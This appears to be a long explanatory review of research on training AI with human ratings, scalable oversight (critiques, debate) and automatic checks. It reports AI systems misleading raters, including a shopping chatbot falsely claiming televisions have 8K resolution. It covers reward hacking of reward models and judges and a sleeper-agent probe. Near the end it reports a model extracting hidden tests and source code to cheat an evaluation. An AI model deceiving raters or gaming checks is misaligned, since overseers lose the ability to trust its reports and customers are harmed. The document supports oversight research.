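The run with the full story had no human raters, so it didn't measure the false positive rate either. Its policy still got 28% of questions wrong, and those wrong answers may have been more convincing than before training. Even so, higher accuracy could leave people better off. If the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, raters would accept about 24 of the 51 wrong answers per hundred questions before training and about 20 of the 28 afterwards.

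The programming task had milder problems. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long and were cut off before the end. Programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming result.

### The reply, and what survives

Chandna and colleagues published the forum version of their critique with a reply from the original authors, who describe their work as a "model organism", a system that researchers build to show a particular failure so they can study it. The flaws in the reward models were therefore part of the design. But the authors had not prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that training a policy with an exploitable reward does not amount to intending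 the deception that results.

They defend the realism of their set-up on the grounds that popular reinforcement learning software commonly shortens long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this, even if the leading ones have enough. They hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. Earlier experiments had also withheld the story from human judges. Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in the experiment this set-up was meant to follow had other help, such as debates between models and a tool that verified quotations.

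Comparing the reward model to hurried raters is reasonable up to a point. At an ordinary reading speed, someone can read about a fifth of a 5,000-token story in three minutes. But they could also use that time to look for a quotation in the text, whereas the reward model could not check anything. Giving the policy a shortened story is harder to defend, because raters' lack of time is no reason to withhold evidence from the policy. A developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid withholding it.

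The 2024 paper also described its method as "a standard RLHF pipeline", which is hard to reconcile with later calling it a model organism. Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentions the missing information. An appendix table does omit the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so readers could not tell from the table what each model saw.

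The measurements of human raters still stand, and the critique does not challenge them. These policies did become better at convincing people that wrong answers were right, including people who had the whole passage. The experiment therefore shows that when a policy learns to write arguments that satisfy a reward model lacking the evidence, those arguments can also persuade people who have it. This is a finding about training under poor supervision, and it gives little idea of how often, or how strongly, the same thing happens when developers give the policy and the reward model what they need.

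In the control run, correctness rose when the researchers rewarded it directly. This is evidence against the strongest version of the critique, that the policy could learn nothing except persuasion. If the researchers also shortened the stories in that run, the policy must have learned to use clues to the right answers in the text it could see. A reward model without the story provided little incentive to use those clues.

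The programming result is stronger, since even the critics doubt that the cut-off texts explain it. But the model was rewarded when its program passed two simple tests, which stood in for human ratings. The result is best read as evidence about what happens when raters test too little and the model learns to pass their tests without solving the problem.

### Ratings given before the consequences

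In the main setting of *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing among three products. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution, for example, has to ask which ones have it. Companies typically ask for a rating at the end of the conversation, before the customer has used the product. The rating therefore depends on how well the customer expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating.

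The researchers propose asking for the rating after the customer has learned the outcome. As real outcomes are slow and can do harm, they simulate them in three steps:

1. The customer talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy.
2. A separate simulation works out what happens next, such as whether the television has the required resolution.
3. The rater sees this outcome and then judges the conversation.

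The simulation doesn't take the chatbot's claims into account, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by making things up. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

They trained chatbots on immediate ratings and on ratings given after the outcome, using a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, in place of customers and raters. A chatbot scored 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked the required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the average score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With ratings given after the outcome, satisfaction and the score both rose.

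Two hundred people then tried Llama-3-8B chatbots trained in the two ways. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had found out whether the product met their requirement.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Score for the purchase | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
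| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served customers far better.

This experiment avoids one of the main objections to the reading task, because the chatbot could always have given the right answer. But no person supplied the ratings used in training. The human study also did not include the chatbot as it was before training, so it shows that one kind of training gave better results than the other, but not how much harm the immediate ratings did. The evidence that performance fell during training comes from simulated customers.

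Raters who wait for the outcome may still miss some mistakes. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. If the chatbot had wrongly told them that none of the televisions had 8K resolution, they would have left without one and had no reason to lower their rating. Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot with an "oracle" version of the method, which gives the rater all the relevant information about the outcome, but developers can use this version only if they have that information.

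### Misleading as an effect and as an aim

None of these experiments shows that a system set out to mislead anyone. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from what he called bullshit. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. Training that rewards persuasive arguments could produce behaviour resembling either.

The reading policy looks closer to bullshit. The policy that Chandna and colleagues trained with the original code picked the same letter almost every time and then argued for it. Since its choice barely depended on the question, it can hardly have been hiding the right answer. Liang and colleagues' chatbot had the right answer in its input, so its false claims about 8K look more like lies. But it may have learned to say yes when a customer asks about a feature. Researchers could test this by giving it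 the same table and asking, as a stock-keeper would, which televisions have 8K resolution. If it answered the stock-keeper correctly but still misled the customer, that would show it can use the information and that its answer depends on who is asking. Researchers would still have to find out whether it makes false claims in order to change what customers believe.

Whether a system aims to look successful or just has a bad habit that raters approve of makes no difference to someone who buys the wrong television, and Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation doesn't depend on it. But it does affect whether a fix works. If a robot hand just had a bad habit, the habit would stop earning approval once the white lines let raters see depth, and further training would remove it. A system that aimed to look successful might search for another illusion that the lines did not expose.

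Examining a model's internal activity might reveal whether it is deceiving raters. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe based on a method by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024). The original method had been tested on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. It ranked flawed programs as more suspicious than sound ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the programming model after RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing, even though Wen and colleagues tried many settings and reported the best result.

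The sleeper agent behaves differently when it sees its trigger, and this may leave a clear trace in its internal activity. A policy that has only learned to write code that passes simple tests may have no such trace, because it may not represent its wrong programs as wrong. Or it may represent them as wrong in a form that this probe cannot read. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Either way, a developer who ran the probe on such a policy and found nothing suspicious would learn almost nothing about whether its programs worked.

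## Helping raters judge work they cannot judge alone

The white lines in the robot hand's scene and the delay in rating the shopping chatbot gave raters more information, so their approval matched success more closely, even though the raters were no smarter.

Research on "scalable oversight" tries to help raters judge work that is too long or too technical for them to judge alone, usually by having AI models assist them. Raters need to stay accurate as the policy learns from their assisted ratings, so improving their accuracy on its current output is not enough. A model that can find flaws and argue clearly can also hide flaws and argue for false claims. Researchers therefore need to test whether the assistance improves raters' accuracy more than it improves the system's ability to mislead them.

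### Critiques, debate and task splitting

A critique is a model's written list of possible faults in the policy's answer to a question. The rater checks each point before giving a rating. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that should open files only from a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's version checked whether the file's path started with /safedir. The critique pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A rater who had missed this could easily confirm it by trying a folder called /safedir2.

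Debate sets two models against each other:

1. Each model gets a different answer to the same question and argues for it.
2. Over several rounds, each replies to the other's arguments.
3. A rater, usually called the judge, reads the exchange and picks an answer.
4. If the debate is part of training, the winner gets the reward.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, imagines a city considering a charge for driving into the centre at peak hours. One copy of a model argues to a judge for the charge, and another argues against it. If the first leaves out the cost to local shops, the second has a reason to mention it. The judge may end up with a narrower question, such as whether to give up $1 million in business profits for $1 million in public health benefits.

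Task splitting divides the work into parts that a person can check. Raters can't judge a summary of a long book unless they have read the book. But a model can summarise each page, then each chapter from the page summaries, and then the book from the chapter summaries. A rater can check any of these steps by reading a few pages of text.

Small errors add up when a task is split into many parts. If a result depends on 50 steps and raters judge each one correctly 98% of the time, they will judge all 50 correctly only 36% of the time. Splitting can also lose information. A summary of page 12 may omit a detail that becomes important on page 300. According to BlueDot Impact, few safety researchers were still working directly on task splitting in early 2024, because many problems are hard to break into simple parts.

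### Critiques and the errors that raters miss

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to imitate people's critiques of summaries. They then asked raters to find as many faults as they could in summaries written by the model, by people doing their best, and by people who had planted a hard-to-spot fault. Half the time, raters also saw eight critiques by the model.

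With this help, raters found 45% of the planted faults, compared with 27% without it. They weren't just accepting whatever the model wrote, since the people who had planted the faults considered 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted raters' criticisms. But assisted raters made many more criticisms, so they also made more invalid ones.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but the models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. They also compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that explanation was catching up in larger models, so a model may recognise faults that it doesn't point out to the rater.

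McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to computer code and from imitation to RLHF. They trained their critic, CriticGPT, on contractors' ratings of critiques. To help the contractors rate critiques accurately, the researchers had each one first insert a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT had written, describe the bug, and check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractor then compared several critiques of the program, already knowing one bug that a good critique should mention.

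CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

However, CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs and trivial faults much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone. The researchers could adjust how many problems CriticGPT listed. Longer lists caught more real bugs but included more false ones, and the researchers did not know which balance would be best for training.

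In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters disagreed this strongly with a "flawless" rating only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged, and some raters may have believed a false critique.

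### Debate over a text the judge cannot read

In two experiments, debaters read a story that the judge could not see. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about the story, and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which software marked as genuine.

For comparison, the researchers used "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a worst-case version of RLHF, because the judge hears from one expert who may be trying to mislead them.

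| Experiment | Debaters and advisers | Judges | Correct with debate | Correct with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 54% |

The human debaters in the first experiment came mostly from New York University's debate team. In 52% of the consultancies with people that judges got wrong, the mistake was partly due to their failure to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. Michael and colleagues expect that with more skilled experts, judges would find it harder to get evidence out of dishonest advisers, but honest debaters would overlook useful evidence less often.

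Debate showed no benefit when GPT-4 did the arguing, and GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges who consulted it were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, improved models' debates by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges with no help were right 60% of the time. Making debaters more persuasive increased a judge model's accuracy, whereas making advisers more persuasive reduced it. Supporters of debate hope for this result, especially now that AI models can out-persuade experts in typed conversations.

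This result depends on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer was correct. The models had also been through RLHF, which tends to make them honest, so a model that habitually deceives people might behave differently.

### When the judge can see everything

Someone who rates a program or a proof can usually see all of it. Debate about a story the judge cannot see may help mainly by bringing the judge evidence, which would be less useful for programs and proofs. Earlier debate experiments without hidden information had mixed results.

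*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge model on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. For comparison, the proposer also defended its answer without a critic. The critic improved verdicts in three pairings, lowering the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, and made no difference in the other two.

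The pairings that succeeded were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other pairings, the judge checked less once there was a critic and tended to summarise the critique. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single critique.

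People have gained from debate too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. All participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference.

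Even so, 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. When the second question concerned a related point that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this could easily be chance. Results varied among judge models that had no mistaken beliefs built in. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could also be chance.

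Consultancy is a weak comparison because the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In practice, a rater could ask a leading model which answer is correct. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared several forms of help with this approach in two studies with people, and none had an overall advantage over it. Its researchers knew of no published method that had beaten this approach in tests with human judges and a leading model.

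### Raters who rely on the helper

A helper can raise a rater's overall accuracy while leading the rater to reward more wrong answers, which is a serious problem for training. In an invented example, a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. An unaided rater accepts 60 of the right answers and rejects 12 of the wrong ones, so 72 verdicts are correct. With a helper, the rater accepts 76 right answers but rejects only 8 wrong ones. Correct verdicts rise to 84, but the rater now rewards 12 wrong answers instead of 8.

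Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on eight sets of safety-related tasks. Raters who had help corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. A form of help called Top-2 raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Splitting the questions into subtasks left people's accuracy 25.1 points lower than Top-2 did on questions the AI had got right, which puts it below the baseline.

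Help can also make raters more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave people checking an AI agent's work a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

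The outcome was better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where people checked requests for a court to rule against someone who had not responded to a claim. Each request had to meet separate requirements, such as matching the original complaint. An AI assistant that cited its evidence raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and made the review 24% to 34% faster. Accuracy rose both for requests that people should have accepted and for those they should have rejected. This shows that an assistant can help with a task that is already divided into parts, but not that dividing the task helped.

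### Training with a critic

All these experiments measured judgements of finished output. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether help still works when a policy learns from the judgements, using a model as the judge. RLAIF is the version of RLHF in which an AI model gives the feedback.

The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems and used a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to judge its solutions. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw a critique written by the model in training. That model earned a reward for its critique when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure success.

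Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that. A model rewarded for right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that model and the one trained without a critic. The model trained with the critic also learned more slowly, partly because the researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter, which makes it harder to compare the models with and without a critic at the same point in training.

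The result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious criticisms.

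This is the best evidence so far that help can outpace deception during training. It comes from mathematics problems with definite answers, and no person judged the solutions.

### Does help have to work every time?

Sceptics object that helping raters works only if they then catch nearly every deceptive answer, because training rewards the ones they miss. If raters with help still accept one kind of wrong answer, the policy will learn to produce that kind.

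A simplified calculation shows when this is a serious problem. Suppose raters accept every right answer, along with half of the wrong ones if they have no help and 2% if they do. Suppose also that training is strong enough that the policy gives only answers raters accept, in the same relative proportions as before training.

| Right answers before training | Wrong answers after training, raters without help | Wrong answers after training, raters with help |
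|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 95% |

If the policy can already do the task half the time, helping the raters removes almost all its errors. If it hardly ever succeeds, most of the answers that raters accept are still wrong. The objection is therefore strongest for tasks at the limit of what the policy can do, which are also the tasks on which raters most need help. The calculation leaves out anything new the policy learns, which could be better ways to solve the problem or better ways to fool the rater.

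One reply is that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. A false claim has a weakness for an opponent to find, so training both sides should favour the truth. Khan and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and that this advantage grew as the models became more persuasive overall. This supports the reply for questions that quotations can settle.

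*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how a debater's rhetorical tricks affect judges. In the study, 369 people judged debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to shape the judge's view of later evidence. These tricks shifted judgements by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

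The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six judge models, so the average trick might sway judges less, though training would also select for tricks that work. Only one side used tricks, and a trained opponent could learn to expose them or use them too. The experiment shows that judges respond to things other than the truth, but not that dishonest debaters win overall.

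### Proofs about debate

A second reply, from mathematics, is that a debate can split a task into parts small enough for the judge to check. Suppose one debater claims that 1,024 receipts add up to a certain total, and the other disagrees. The first must give a total for each half of the receipts, and the two must add up to the claimed total. If the claimed total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. After ten rounds of this, they are arguing about a single receipt, which the judge can look at to settle the dispute without adding up all the receipts.

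*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a 2018 theorem that generalises this idea. If both debaters play optimally, a judge who can do only quick calculations can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge may need to inspect only a small part of the debate, even for complex problems.

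Real debaters may not play optimally. An honest debater may know that a long argument is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step, so the debate never reaches a point that the judge can check. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a newer form of debate that addresses this problem. Under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win it with about as much computing power as a dishonest one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains that the guarantee covers problems that split into parts so that, roughly, a tiny error in one part does not overturn the answer to the whole. Nobody knows how many real tasks meet this condition.

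The judge can also make mistakes. In the receipts example, a judge who misreads the last receipt gets the whole question wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore includes two error rates in its guarantees: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. Someone has to measure both rates for each use, and a policy in training may raise them.

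### Helpers trained on human approval

The sceptics' other objection is that if raters decide which critiques are helpful, training can reward a critic for sounding perceptive, just as it can reward a policy for sounding right. Kenton and colleagues ran into a problem of this kind and had to impose a word limit, because their critic had learned to exploit the judge's bias towards length.

Planted bugs partly solve the problem, because they give raters a known bug to check a critique against. In automated evaluations, critics that McAleese and colleagues trained without planted bugs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. But contractors can plant only bugs they understand, and a policy may learn to make mistakes they would never have thought of. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics could introduce consistent biases into the ratings. They did not test this by training a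 policy on assisted ratings, because of the cost.

Developers could also discard verdicts that judges are unsure about. When Khan and colleagues dropped judgements with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. This protects training only if judges' confidence continues to track their accuracy. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 90% sure tended to be overconfident, even in debates. Training only on confident verdicts also gives a policy more reward for making judges feel certain.

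## Training with automatic checks instead of human ratings

Where a computer can test the output, developers can leave raters out of training altogether. The procedure otherwise resembles RLHF. The policy attempts a task several times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score comes from an automatic check, such as one of these:

- A game result. A program applies the rules and determines who won.
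- A unit test. A short program runs the policy's code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right one.
- A proof checker. Software reads a proof written in a formal language and confirms that every step follows from earlier ones.

These checks don't measure whether an attempt looks sensible. Human raters might have marked down AlphaGo's move 37, but such a move could reduce the program's reward only if it led to lost games. Similarly, code that every reviewer would find bizarre gets full marks if it passes its tests.

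### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 was first trained to imitate human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), started with random moves and learned only from the results of games against itself, yet it became stronger than the version that beat Lee. A Go program can therefore become superhuman without human examples or ratings.

Go is well suited to this kind of training. Every game has a winner, so even a program that plays at random against itself can learn which moves tend to go with winning. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the program, so the games never become hopelessly hard. A language model has neither advantage when it attempts a difficult mathematics problem. If all its attempts fail, they all get the same score, and training has nothing to reinforce.

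### The case against human ratings

In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that human ratings are too weak a signal to produce superhuman skill. His post *RLHF is just barely RL* imagines training AlphaGo with RLHF, by having people compare pairs of board positions and say which they prefer. Karpathy thought this would work much less well than rewarding wins, because the positions people like do not always lead to a win and the program would soon learn to exploit the reward model, which he called a "vibe check".

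If human raters only reported the winner of each game, they would be as accurate as a computer, but far too slow for the millions of games that training might need.

Karpathy accepted that many language model tasks have no equivalent of winning a game. For example, it is unclear how to score a summary of an article objectively. The Decoder reported that he has since become doubtful about reinforcement learning for language models in general.

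David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue more broadly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems are approaching the limits of what they can learn from human data. They predict that future agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from experience. They object to human "prejudgement", in which a person rates an action before seeing its consequences, because a policy trained on such ratings cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate.

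Silver and Sutton would reward measured consequences instead, such as a student's exam results. People's reports can also count. If someone eats a cake and says it tasted good, that report is a consequence of the recipe. The delayed ratings that Liang and colleagues tested with shopping chatbots follow the same principle. According to the essay *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver restated this view in an April 2026 interview with WIRED.

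Human ratings do limit how good a policy can get at work that raters consistently undervalue, but raters whose errors are random can still train a policy that outperforms them. Measured results can also arrive too late to use in training, as with a company's ten-year strategy.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used automatic checks in training two language models. Both were built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to predict text. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, directly from this base model with reinforcement learning, using no example answers or human ratings.

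R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. An answer earned 1 point if it matched the reference answer, or if its code passed the tests, and 0 otherwise. (A further reward for using the required layout is left out here.) The algorithm then compared each answer's reward r with those of the other answers in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}$$

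Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an A of 1.73 and each wrong one has an A of −0.58. If only one is right, its A is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If none is right, all the answers score the same and the model learns nothing from the group.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. At a minute per answer, checking them by hand would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work. RLHF avoids this by using a reward model to score answers, but DeepSeek's researchers chose not to use one for reasoning problems because they had observed that policies learn to exploit reward models during large-scale training.

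On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from 16 attempts. Both of the trained model's scores are well above the average for human competitors, though the best competitors also score far above that average. The model's answers also grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its own reasoning and tried alternatives.

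R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed English and Chinese, and performed poorly at tasks such as writing. The researchers therefore trained a second model, R1, in four stages:

1. Imitation. The model learned from thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. To make them, people rewrote some of R1-Zero's correct solutions, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results.
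2. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
3. Further imitation, using about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 on other subjects.
4. Further reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps. Automatic checks scored the reasoning problems, and in the last 400 steps reward models for helpfulness and safety scored general requests.

The table shows results after each stage. Codeforces is a programming competition site with ratings like those in chess. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judging model prefers the tested model's replies, as a substitute for users' preferences.

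| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 24.7% |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 1534 | 50.1% |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0% | 1687 | 55.8% |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1% | 1746 | 62.1% |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8% | 2029 | 87.6% |

The automatic checks in stage 2 added 15 points on AIME and fewer than 6 on AlpacaEval, while stage 4 added less than 2 points on AIME and more than 25 on AlpacaEval. This fits Lambert's view that preference training mainly improves style. But stage 4 combined both kinds of reward, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributed to these gains.

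Even the preference rewards relied little on direct human ratings. To train the reward model for helpfulness, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, compare 66,000 pairs of replies. Human ratings may still have had an indirect influence, because DeepSeek found that some web pages in its initial training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, and OpenAI had trained its chat models on human ratings.

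### What the checks leave out

R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, which shows how a quality can suffer when no check covers it. A right answer earned the same reward whether or not anyone could follow the reasoning. When the researchers added the reward for keeping to one language, the model's performance fell slightly, but they kept the reward because people prefer readable answers.

People also decide what to check. DeepSeek's researchers left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. They made little use of software engineering tasks because those take a long time to evaluate. For competitive programming problems whose original tests were not public, they had a model write candidate tests. They discarded tests that rejected solutions known to be correct and kept those that exposed known mistakes. The quality of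 the tests therefore depended on solutions programmers had already submitted.

The researchers expect systems trained this way to surpass people at any task that a computer can check effectively, however hard it is for humans. They call tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, an open challenge. Many jobs include both kinds of work. Unit tests can confirm that a payroll program calculates tax correctly in the cases they cover, but they usually won't show whether another programmer could maintain the program or whether the company needed it.

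### Mathematics in 2026

Proofs of open problems are now among the strongest evidence that AI systems can exceed human experts, because specialists have already tried and failed to solve many of these problems. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Anthropic and Google have also reported advances.

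In August OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. Each came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its model produced the mathematical arguments, and that staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians think it means, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains. Suppose a formal version of a theorem about prime numbers accidentally applies only to even primes greater than 2. No such numbers exist, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

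OpenAI's largest release came on 6 October. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version that a computer can check. Experts have to check the rest by reading the arguments, which can take months or years for a major result. If the proofs are correct, the model has outperformed the best humans on those problems. But OpenAI chose which problems to pose and which results to publish, so the release does not show how the model compares with mathematicians across the subject.

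It also provides little evidence about what kind of feedback made the model so capable. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of the training used human ratings and how much used automatic checks. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company has not named the model or published the prompts.

Mathematicians also want to understand a proof and build on it, not only know that it is correct. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* describes doubts about whether the solutions are clear enough for that. A proof checker doesn't reward a policy for writing clearly, but a mathematician who rated proofs might well do so.

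### Passing the check without doing the task

A policy can pass an automatic check without doing the task correctly, just as it can win human approval without doing so. For example, when Wen and colleagues used two simple unit tests as a reward, the policy learned to write programs that passed them but failed the full set of tests. Tests can also reject correct solutions, as OpenAI found in its audits of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. A policy trained on such tests would learn to guess what the test's author expected, even where another repair was just as good.

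More capable models can even attack the check itself. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It estimated the model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

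| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and other results that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation that the model sometimes cheats.

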